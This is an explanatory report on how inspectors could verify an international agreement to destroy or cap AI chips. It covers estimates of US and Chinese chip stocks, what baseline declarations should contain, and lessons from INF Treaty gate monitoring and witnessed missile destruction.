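# Verifying an International Agreement to Destroy AI Chips or Cut Computing Power

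## What a chip destruction agreement would require inspectors to prove

A chip destruction agreement would be a form of arms control in which countries, mainly the United States and China, slow the development of artificial intelligence by destroying an agreed share of the specialised chips it runs on. Several AI safety researchers have proposed versions of it. No such agreement exists, and as of early December 2026 no government has said it is negotiating one. Like the treaties that cut nuclear arsenals, it would depend on verification, because neither side would give up such valuable chips without a way to check that the other had done the same.

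### Chips, datacentres and fabs

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models. Training is the long computation that produces a model from data, and inference is running the finished model. The best-known AI chips are the datacentre GPUs (graphics processing units) sold by Nvidia, an American company. Google designs its own, the TPU, and China's Huawei has the Ascend series. Owners usually install AI chips by the thousand in datacentres, buildings that supply electricity, cooling and fast links between chips.

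Factories called fabs make the processor dies for AI chips on silicon wafers. Advanced packaging then joins the finished dies to stacks of fast memory to make a working chip. Very few companies can do any of this. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the lithography machines that the most advanced fabs need.

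Chips differ too much in computing power for a plain count to be fair. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, rated Nvidia's H200 about 30% more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, then the best Chinese chip. If the United States scrapped 100,000 H200s and China scrapped 100,000 Ascend 910Cs, the United States would lose about 30% more computing power. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, the H200's predecessor. A facility with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts, by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. The conversion is open to dispute because an H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100 but has more memory, so it counts as one H100e or more depending on the measure. Negotiators would have to agree on a table of values before counting began.

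AI progress comes from both more computation and better algorithms, but computing power is easier to control because chips are physical objects with serial numbers and invoices, while an algorithm can be emailed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), consider checking practical because the chips are expensive and specialised and frontier development needs thousands of them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The US government had already focused on computing power for its own reasons. McGuire, who worked in the Biden administration, recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that officials in 2021 and 2022 expected models to keep improving as developers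 used more computing power.

However, AI capability is only loosely tied to the number of chips, and the link weakens over time because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. The chips that remained under an agreement would therefore support more capable AI each year. Destroying chips delays AI progress, and the length of the delay depends on how fast algorithms improve.

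### The proposals

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that some US–China deals to slow AI would be easy to enforce, despite the common complaint that enforcement would be too hard. In one such deal, each country would destroy a fraction of its chips once AI reaches some level of capability.

His argument depends on the difference between checking that a chip is gone and checking what a chip is doing. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, so if a country keeps its chips and promises only to run existing models, someone has to examine the work the chips do. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification describes several ways to do this, including keeping logs of chip activity, re-running a sample of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust, and inferring the type of work from power draw and network traffic. The logs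 may expose commercial or military secrets, and it is hard to prevent a determined cheater from fooling the indirect measurements. Destroying the chips avoids both problems because it leaves no work to examine.

Greenblatt thinks a well-executed comprehensive deal would probably be better than this plan, since chips that survive under supervision could still do safety research or ordinary economic work. The plan also requires both governments to have a good estimate of how many chips the other country's developers control, and errors in that estimate do more damage when the cut is deeper. He thinks intelligence agencies could probably get within about 5%, which he considers enough for a minimal version. He is optimistic partly because he does not expect anyone to hide chips in earnest until fairly late, so normal business records should exist.

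Inspectors could not tell from examining chips whether AI had reached the proposal's trigger, "some level of AI capability." Testing the models may not settle it either, since MIRI reports that as of 2026 capabilities were outpacing evaluators' ability to measure them. The two governments would have to agree that the trigger had been reached or fix a date in advance. They could also disagree about the fraction of chips to destroy. Suppose one side holds 10 million H100e and the other 1 million (invented numbers). If both destroy half, they end with 5 million and 500,000. The leader keeps its ten-to-one advantage but has scrapped ten times as much hardware, so either side could argue that the bargain is unfair.

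Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, has made a similar case in "Cull the GPUs". His team's broader programme, *AI 2040: Plan A*, also depends on a verified US–China slowdown, as he explained in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, goes much further in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute* (2026), proposing to eliminate both advanced AI chips and the factories that build them through an international commitment with ways for countries to check on one another. Governments would buy out the companies involved and pay people to hand over unaccounted-for chips, perhaps well above the market price. Further programmes would keep anyone from starting again, and Krueger accepts that these might include surveillance of former industry workers. He expects the approach to become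 less effective the longer it is delayed, because chips and chipmaking know-how spread and any sweep is bound to miss something.

One reader of Krueger's post asked whether he meant to close TSMC entirely, given that he also expects people to keep using smartphones and laptops. The post leaves this open. Advanced fabs make phone processors as well as AI chips, so if an agreement let them keep running, inspectors would have to tell the two kinds of production apart. Closing the fabs would be simpler to verify but far more costly.

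### Destroying, switching off, capping and halting production

These proposals combine measures that place different demands on inspectors. Once a chip has been destroyed beyond repair, inspectors do not need to monitor it again.

Chips that are switched off keep their value and can be switched back on, so inspectors would have to monitor them indefinitely. Koopmanschap and Barten treat switching chips off as the fallback for cases where inspectors cannot establish what a set of chips is doing. The operator cuts the power, and inspectors keep confirming that it stays off.

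A cap limits total computing power and may not require anyone to destroy chips. In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, the investor Albert Wenger suggests that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new datacentres each may build. One advantage of this limit is that very large datacentres are visible from space. But gigawatts are a crude measure of computing power, because newer chips do more computation with the same electricity. A country could stay within a limit on new construction while replacing old chips with better ones in its existing datacentres.

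Halting production leaves today's chips running but cuts off their replacements, so its effect depends on how long chips last. The draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips. Its *Article VI AI chip production monitoring* explains that an AI chip typically lasts only a few years, whereas a factory can add to the supply for many.

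Destroying chips sets a country back only temporarily if its fabs keep making new ones. If the fabs make a constant number of chips a year and each chip lasts four years, the country's stock equals four years of output. Destroying half the stock while the fabs keep running sets the country back by two years of production, and the setback is shorter if output is growing. An agreement to destroy chips therefore needs some rule about new ones, even if it only requires each side to report them.

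### Five things to establish

What the agreement limits, in the end, is the residual stock: all the computing power a side still has afterwards, declared or not. In H100e,

R = D − X + N + U

where R is the residual stock, D the stock a side declared at the start, X the part of it that has been destroyed, N the chips added since, and U the undeclared stock, meaning chips that a side holds but left out of its declaration, by mistake or on purpose. To trust a figure for R, inspectors would have to establish that:

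1. the starting count is right;
2. declared chips stay where they are until their turn comes;
3. the chips destroyed are real and beyond repair;
4. new production is accounted for;
5. no large undeclared stock exists.

The errors add up, and different errors can look the same from outside. Suppose a side declares 1,000,000 H100e and agrees to destroy half. If it shreds dummies in place of 50,000 H100e of real chips and keeps the real ones in a warehouse, it ends up with 550,000 H100e instead of 500,000. It would also end up with 550,000 if it destroyed everything it promised but a packaging plant made 50,000 H100e that no inspector recorded.

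The starting count comes from the baseline declaration, each side's first formal statement of how many chips it has, of which types, and where. Inspectors can visit the listed sites, count the chips, and compare the totals with production and sales records. Before they do, the treaty has to specify which chips belong to each side's total. A Chinese company may rent computing power from a datacentre in Singapore that is full of American chips. Greenblatt refers to the chips that each country's developers control, which suggests counting by user, but inspectors with access only to sites in China and the US could not count that way. The same problem arises in export policy. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) describes a US rule of November 2026 that restricts exports to datacentres providing "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies based in China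 and other countries under US arms embargoes.

Months or years may pass between counting the chips and destroying them. During that time, a declared site's inventory will change as technicians replace failed chips and operators move servers between buildings. Inspectors therefore need a chain of custody, an unbroken record showing that each chip is the same one they counted earlier. Without it, a country could keep its best chips by substituting its worst ones for destruction.

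Destroying a single chip is easy, but the inspector must also confirm that it is a working chip of the declared type. Large datacentres accumulate dead chips, and a side would readily offer those first. The agreement must also define "beyond repair". Breaking only the circuit board would leave the processor and its memory intact, and somebody could mount them on a new board. The memory is also a scarce product in its own right.

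Verifying new production requires inspectors at fabs and packaging plants. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. They judge this feasible today because few such plants exist, and governments could halt production if tracking failed.

Inspectors know where to go and what to examine for the other four tasks, but when they search for undeclared stock, they must gain confidence that there are no chips in places nobody has listed. A hundred H100e fit inside a 12-metre shipping container. No inspectorate could rule out every container, so the standard has to be "no large undeclared stock", with "large" measured against what the agreement leaves each side. Krueger's buybacks would help with private owners and smugglers, who may prefer money to risk, but would do little about a government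 hiding chips as a matter of policy.

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, similarly divide the enforcement of AI agreements in general into three tasks: keeping monitored chips under control, keeping new chips from being diverted, and detecting hidden capacity. They sorted the measures in eight existing proposals and found that chips already under control had received most attention. Hidden capacity had received less, though they think enforcement is most likely to fail there. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was carrying out its part. It offers little on destruction, since chips in their scheme mostly stay in use under supervision.

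Greenblatt's claim that destruction is easy to check applies to only part of the task. Once chips are destroyed, inspectors no longer need to know what those chips are computing, which removes a lot of work. But inspectors must still establish how many chips existed at the start, monitor what leaves the factories, and search for hidden stockpiles, and destruction makes none of this easier.

### Where governments stand

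At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

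Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how that would work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has urged Washington to take the modest first step of using the dialogue to prepare verification measures for the risks of rapid growth in AI capability.

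Nobody has inspected a datacentre under a treaty like this, so the evidence on whether the five tasks are feasible is indirect. Sales and production figures help estimate the starting count, but companies compiled them for investors and customers. Under arms-control treaties, inspectors have monitored factory gates and witnessed the destruction of missiles, which are far bigger and fewer than chips. Smuggling cases show how smugglers get chips past export controls, though only the cases that were discovered can be studied. Satellite studies and hardware tests can measure how well a method performs, but usually without a government trying to defeat it.

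## Estimating how many chips each side has

Neither the US nor the Chinese government publishes an inventory of its country's AI chips, so outsiders have to estimate the number. One approach, used in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), is to add up individual computer systems from press reports and company announcements. Many owners announce little, and the paper's dataset covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity in March 2025. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat such figures for China as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

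Counting sales works better, because a few companies sell nearly all AI chips and most of those companies report revenue to investors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, publishes detailed estimates based on sales.

### From revenue to chips

For Nvidia, the largest seller, the calculation has four steps:

1. Take Nvidia's quarterly revenue from datacentre computing products, and remove a few per cent for software and cloud services.
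2. Split the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors about each model's share.
3. Divide each model's revenue by its average price, which comes from press reports and analysts.
4. Convert the resulting number of chips into H100e.

In the year to January 2025, Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from datacentre computing. About 80% of that, or $82 billion, came from its Hopper chips, the H100 and H200. At an average price of $28,200, that is about 2.9 million chips. But the price is uncertain. At $25,000, the estimate rises to 3.3 million, and at $32,000 it falls to 2.6 million. Epoch AI therefore runs the calculation many times, drawing each uncertain input from a range, and reports the median with a 90% interval.

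Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025, excluding China. The model had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The two errors nearly cancel in a plain count of chips, but a Blackwell has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so the model was about 7% too low in H100e, even for the company with the best public data.

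Google's TPUs are harder to count because Google does not sell most of them. It buys them from Broadcom, a chip designer that manages their production. Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's revenue from Google, about $12 billion in 2025, and divides it by an estimated price per chip. It calculates that price by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the cost of the processor, memory and packaging, and gets about $12,000 for the seventh-generation TPU. One semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same revenue.

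The largest known error was in an estimate for Amazon, which also designs its own chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated from Amazon's datacentres and analysts' reports that the company had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million, so the estimate was 1.8 times the disclosed number.

### From chips to owners

Nvidia tells investors that about half of its datacentre revenue comes from its four or five biggest customers. These are the American hyperscalers (Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle), which have the largest fleets of datacentres. Epoch AI divides the revenue among them using financial analysts' estimates, which gave Microsoft about 21% and Meta about 11% in 2024. It then checks the result against each company's capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have taken a shrinking part of Meta's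 budget during an AI building boom. That seemed wrong, so the analysts raised the share to about 13%.

Hyperscalers also get discounts, so they can buy more chips per dollar than other customers. If they make up a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than other customers, they get (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips per dollar as the average buyer. With *h* at 50% and *d* at 10%, they get about 6% more.

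Epoch AI used electricity capacity to estimate how many GPUs CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, has. CoreWeave ended 2023 with 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of capacity, and ended 2024 with 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts. That is 1,472 watts for each added GPU, including the equipment around it. In 2025 CoreWeave reported its megawatts but not its GPUs, so the analysts divided the new capacity by the estimated power draw of newer chips. This gave a total of about 520,000 GPUs by the end of the year, including some still waiting for a datacentre. As a check, they calculated that the installed GPUs should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, compared with the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

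The analysts assign to China the downgraded models that Nvidia designed to satisfy US export rules, some earlier Nvidia chips, and all of Huawei's Ascend chips. The dataset defines a chip's owner as the company that controls it, even if somebody else uses it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies.

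### Totals for the United States and China

The chip designers in the dataset had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's stock, or about 14 million H100e. Google had around 5 million, almost 4 million of it in TPUs (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). CoreWeave had about 850,000 (811,000 to 866,000) and Elon Musk's xAI about 550,000, which brings the American total to at least 15 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the ranges for individual chips span a factor of about two. The American total should be more accurate, because some of the errors cancel and Nvidia's revenue is public.

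Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total, or about 1 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e, with a median of 660,000. With those chips included, China had roughly 2 million H100e, with a range of about 1.3 million to 2.7 million from the uncertainty about smuggling alone.

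*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates China's computing power at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chinese companies rent about 1 million of that abroad. Without it, the figure falls to 1.8 million, close to the 2 million above. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk took its numbers for legal imports and Huawei chips from Epoch AI's data. A colleague separately estimated the total from the computing power that Chinese models need and also got about 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure has the right order of magnitude.

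Customs records offer another way to count chips, because companies in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, which then have to cross a border. By this method, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China's share was higher when measured by number of chips, about 18%, because it relies on weaker chips.

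All these totals go out of date quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs with a combined computing power of 2 million H100e, half as much as Google's TPU stock nine months earlier. If total sales kept to the trend, the world's stock more than doubled during 2026, and chips sold in the last three months made up almost a fifth of the year-end total. Two honest declarations dated three months apart could therefore differ by far more than 5%.

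### The dispute over Huawei's output

Huawei has become the largest source of new AI computing power in China, at least on paper, but it does not publish its production figures. The estimates for 2025 come from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the brokerage Bernstein, Bloomberg and the US Commerce Department, and cover two models, the Ascend 910B and the more powerful 910C. The last column of the table converts them to H100e at the rates implied by Epoch AI's figures, about 0.35 for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

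| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | about 550,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | about 390,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | 300,000 | about 230,000 (910C only) |
| Commerce Department | 200,000 in total | | 70,000–150,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |

SemiAnalysis's and Bloomberg's figures for the 910C differ by about 50%. The Commerce Department's number may cover only chips made entirely within China, which would exclude those Huawei made with processor dies from TSMC. Epoch AI preferred SemiAnalysis's estimate because it was more detailed, and gave a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. Bernstein's figures fall outside that range, which reflects uncertainty within SemiAnalysis's estimate but leaves out most of the chance that Epoch chose the wrong source. Even the gap between SemiAnalysis's and Bernstein's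 figures, about 160,000 H100e, is 8% of a Chinese total of 2 million.

Such ranges also don't account for bookkeeping mistakes. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its ownership data after finding that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, because it had not subtracted them from the category "Other". The error had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or around 5%. That is about as much computing power as China had bought through official channels.

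### What an undercount leaves behind

How much such errors matter depends on how many chips the agreement destroys. Set a country's true stock to 1 and suppose that it leaves a share *u* out of its declaration. The declared stock is then 1 − *u*. If the country destroys a fraction *f* of what it declared, (1 − *f*)(1 − *u*) of that survives, along with everything it left out. Ignoring new production, the residual stock is

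R = u + (1 − f)(1 − u)

The other side expected 1 − *f* to remain, so the excess is R − (1 − *f*) = *uf*. The excess never exceeds the undeclared share, but it grows relative to the target as the target shrinks. The table shows this effect when 5% of the stock is undeclared. Its last column gives the largest undeclared share that would keep the residual stock within 10% of the target.

| Declared chips destroyed | Target | Left if 5% is undeclared | Excess over target | Largest tolerable undeclared share |
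|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 14.5% | 45% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 1% | about 6% | about 500% | 0.1% |

When Greenblatt suggested that intelligence agencies could estimate chip counts to within 5%, one reader replied that missing 5% before a 90% cut would leave the adversary with 50% more chips than intended, close to the 45% figure above. The reader cited the Huawei dispute and doubted that either country's agencies would do better than independent researchers in the next few years. Each country might also reasonably distrust production records written by the other's chipmakers.

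They disagree less than they seem to, since Greenblatt had only a minimal deal in mind. A 5% undercount hardly matters if each side destroys half its chips, but it matters a great deal if each destroys 90%. The public evidence gives little reason to expect an estimate of China's stock to be accurate to within 5%. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit insiders, so they may know much more than the public, but outsiders cannot tell how much. The American stock is easier to estimate because its main owners are listed companies that report to investors.

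A country could also cheat by exploiting the margin of error in the other side's estimate. Suppose the other side underestimates the country's stock by 5% and accepts any declaration within 5% of its estimate. The country could then declare about 90% of its chips without drawing an objection. After cutting its declared chips by 90%, it would have almost 19% of its original stock, nearly double the target. Narrowing the tolerance would lead to false accusations whenever the estimate was too high.

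An undeclared 5% of the American stock would also pose a greater threat than an undeclared 5% of China's, because the American stock is larger. At the end of 2025, 5% was about 750,000 H100e for the United States and about 100,000 for China. If both sides had destroyed 90% of their chips, China would have been left with about 200,000 H100e, and the undeclared American chips would have been nearly four times that. China would therefore need a more accurate count of American chips, in percentage terms, than the United States would need of Chinese ones.

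### What a baseline declaration should contain

A national total is too vague to check. A reader of ChinaTalk's article wrote that a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. An H100 performs about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic and about two in less precise 8-bit arithmetic, so the figure could mean the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s or 0.8 million.

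For inspectors to be able to catch an error, each side would have to declare, for the same day:

- every site that holds AI chips, including warehouses and repair shops, with its address and electricity supply;
- the model and serial number of each chip there, and whether it is running, idle, broken or waiting for installation;
- the owner and operator of each site and its largest tenants;
- chips in transit, and unsold stock at chip designers, server assemblers and distributors;
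- chips that its companies own or rent in other countries;
- chips it acquired since an agreed date but no longer has, with evidence of what happened to them.

Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out unsold stock, which is large enough to matter. Nvidia held inventory worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30% of a recent quarter's sales. Inspectors can use the history of past chips to check the total, because the chips a country bought and made, minus those it exported and scrapped, should equal the chips it has.

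Listing chip models is necessary because H100e doesn't capture every difference between chips. ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e because their arithmetic is slow. But H20s have plenty of memory bandwidth and are arguably better than H100s at running trained AI models, so a country that could choose which chips to destroy would keep its H20s.

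**Gaming cards.** Epoch AI excludes Nvidia's gaming GPUs, although some AI developers use them. The omission is small by revenue, since close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue comes from datacentre products, but the cards are spread across millions of homes, so nobody could declare them all. A workable rule might be to count any GPU installed in a datacentre, whatever use its maker intended. In 2022, this rule would have counted the Nvidia RTX graphics cards that CoreWeave seems to have had in its fleet.

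**Older chips and lesser-known makes.** The sales data for Nvidia begin in 2022, and Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have since worn out. This barely affects the total, because recent chips provide most of the computing power. But a country could account for a missing chip by claiming that it broke and was thrown away, so the agreement would need a rule on what counts as proof. In China, nine companies other than Huawei, including Alibaba's and Baidu's chip units, have sold about 1.2 million AI chips, according to ChinaTalk's figures. That is nearly as many as Huawei has sold, but their combined computing power is only about 200,000 H100e.

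**Chips held abroad.** ChinaTalk estimates the Chinese total at about 1.8 million H100e if it covers chips in China and 2.8 million if it includes rented ones. The American company Oracle and China's ByteDance have a cluster in Johor, Malaysia. If Oracle owns the hardware, it counts as American under a rule based on ownership, Chinese under one based on use, and neither under one based on location. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to the mainland. These would add more than half to the 1 million H100e that China had officially acquired by the end of 2025. Both sides should therefore report each chip's owner, user and location, and the treaty should specify which of the three determines whose total it counts toward.

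### Records that could test a declaration

Invoices are the obvious place to start, since the buyer and seller each have a copy for every legal sale. They are most useful when the two are in different countries. Washington could use Nvidia's invoices to check what China declared about its legal Nvidia purchases, which ChinaTalk considers the best-known part of the Chinese stock. Huawei sells its chips to Chinese customers, so both copies of the invoice stay in China. Washington would need other evidence for those chips, such as evidence from checks at packaging plants.

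Customs records are useful because two governments log the same shipment, so inspectors can investigate where the entries disagree. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. But customs data can miss many chips even when nobody is cheating, because customs officers record a chip inside a server or phone as part of the finished product. According to *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reported imports and domestic production account for only about half of the chips of all kinds that the United States uses.

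Serial numbers allow a stronger test. Inspectors could take a maker's list of every chip it has shipped to a country, pick numbers at random, and ask to see each chip or evidence of its disposal. If a share *m* of the list is unaccounted for, a sample of *n* chips includes at least one missing chip with probability 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding one, inspectors need to sample about 60 chips if 5% are missing and about 300 if 1% are missing. These samples are large enough no matter how many million chips the country has. The test fails if the maker leaves chips off its list, which a government hiding Huawei chips could tell Huawei to do.

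Electricity bills are harder to forge consistently, because the supplier, the grid operator and the customer all keep data. CoreWeave's figures suggest that 100 megawatts of power for computing equipment could run about 68,000 H100s. The same power could run about 48,000 of Nvidia's B200s, a Blackwell model, which are equivalent to 120,000 H100s. Inspectors who don't know which chips a site uses can therefore estimate its computing power from a bill only to within a factor of almost two. They also can't detect stored chips this way, because those use no electricity.

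## What past arms-control treaties show about gate inspections and witnessed destruction

Governments have stationed inspectors at factory gates and watched each other destroy valuable weapons. The closest precedent for a chip agreement is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987. They agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and each kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years.

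In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) distinguishes verification in which two states check each other, as under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, from the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. A US–China chip agreement would be of the first kind. Panda describes the INF inspections as extremely intrusive and thinks politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has.

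### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The most important missile the treaty banned was the Soviet SS-20, which carried three nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union had assembled it at a plant in the closed city of Votkinsk that was still making a legal missile, the SS-25. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official American history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. But the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, so the inspectors needed a way to measure a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister.

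The United States had no plant with this problem, but for reciprocity it allowed gate inspections at Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile until 1987.

Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant around the clock. They could patrol the fence but not enter the plant. The first 24 Americans and 21 Soviets arrived on 2 July 1988. At Votkinsk, 23 employees of an American contractor, including engineers, linguists, physician assistants and chefs, soon joined the military officers. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who went there in 1991, wrote in a letter in the FAS history that everyone also took 12-hour shifts watching the traffic from a small metal building. She wrote that the 30 of them lived on about 2.5 acres and had to ask a day ahead for permission to leave, which the Russians often refused.

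The inspection protocol, also hosted by FAS, specified what inspectors could do with vehicles leaving Votkinsk:

1. They could weigh and measure any vehicle. If it was too small or too light to hold an SS-20 or its longest stage, they had to let it go.
2. If a vehicle was big enough but the plant declared that it held no missile, they could look inside. The plant then had to show that any large container or covered object was not a banned missile.
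3. If the plant declared a missile, they could measure and weigh its canister and take an image of the contents. Eight times a year they could also have a canister opened.

The Soviets could not predict which canisters the Americans would open, so even eight openings a year made it risky to hide an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister. The later START treaty, which covered longer-range weapons, kept gate monitoring. It required at least 30 minutes' warning before a large covered object reached the gate, according to the State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*.

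At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week, but few checks took long. Soviet inspectors used a measuring tape and a fixed rod to see whether cargo was larger than the first stage of a Pershing II, initially defined as 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across.

### The CargoScan dispute

The Americans planned to measure the missiles inside their canisters with CargoScan, an X-ray machine big enough for a railcar. Soviet engineers had to put up the building for it, and Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents and operating procedures. The machine was not ready until January 1990, a year and a half after the inspectors arrived. The Moscow Times (2015) reports that Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty were by then using the delay as evidence that nobody could verify peace.

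On 1 March 1990 the plant declared a railcar with a missile inside. The Americans measured it by hand and asked to scan it. Soviet officials refused because they had not yet accepted that CargoScan was ready and had questions about X-ray safety and storing the scans on magnetic tape. Both sides agreed to leave the railcar in a building in the American compound, where the inspectors watched it constantly. On 9 March the plant announced it was taking the railcar away. The American commander protested and used his right to have the canister opened. Two more railcars left that day after manual inspection but without a scan.

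US Secretary of State James Baker complained to Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, and the governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of talks, they agreed on technical changes that met the Soviet concerns, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month.

Despite the dispute, the Americans could still measure railcars and open canisters when the machine was unavailable. But they lacked their main instrument for the first 21 months of gate monitoring, while the two countries were already destroying missiles. A similar delay would be worse for chips, because the world's AI computing power would more than triple in 21 months if growth continued at its 2026 pace.

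### Destroying the missiles

Before destroying anything, the two countries exchanged lists of their missiles and the missiles' locations. Inspectors checked the lists between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect in June 1988. From then on, a missile could be only at a listed site or on its way between sites, according to the treaty text published by the Reagan Library (1987). A move could take no more than 25 days. Within 48 hours after it ended, the owner had to report the route and the missile's location at least once for every four days of the trip.

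Each side could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, falling to ten by the end. These covered only current and former sites on the lists. Neither side could demand a challenge inspection of an undeclared site, so each relied on its satellites and other national technical means to look for hidden missiles. The treaty banned interference with those means.

FAS's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* required inspectors to be present at the destruction of each missile. The owner gave 30 days' notice, and an inspector confirmed the type and number of missiles just before work began. Crews then burned or blew up the rocket stages and crushed what remained. They had to cut launchers in two somewhere other than a joint, so that nobody could bolt them back together. Representatives of both countries signed a record of the result.

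The treaty let each country remove the nuclear warhead and guidance parts before destroying a missile, so each country kept the most dangerous part. A chip agreement could not safely exempt the processor or its memory in the same way.

The Soviet Union destroyed 72 of its SS-20 missiles by launching them, which the treaty allowed for up to 100 missiles in the first six months. American inspectors watched every launch, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's official history. They also watched the last SS-20 explode at Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia, on 12 May 1991. By then the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, both within the three years allowed. Including launchers and other equipment, the totals were 5,439 Soviet and 2,332 American items, according to the US government's International Information Programs.

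The United States destroyed its 677 intermediate-range missiles at an uneven pace. It had destroyed only 164 after one year and 326 after two, leaving more than half for the final year, partly because it had to withdraw whole military units at a time. To keep the two forces comparable near the end, the treaty limited each side after 29 months to deployed launchers for missiles carrying 171 warheads. An SS-20 counted as three warheads and a Pershing II as one. Counting AI chips in H100-equivalents would serve the same purpose, but the parties would find it harder to agree on each chip's value than on a missile's warhead count.

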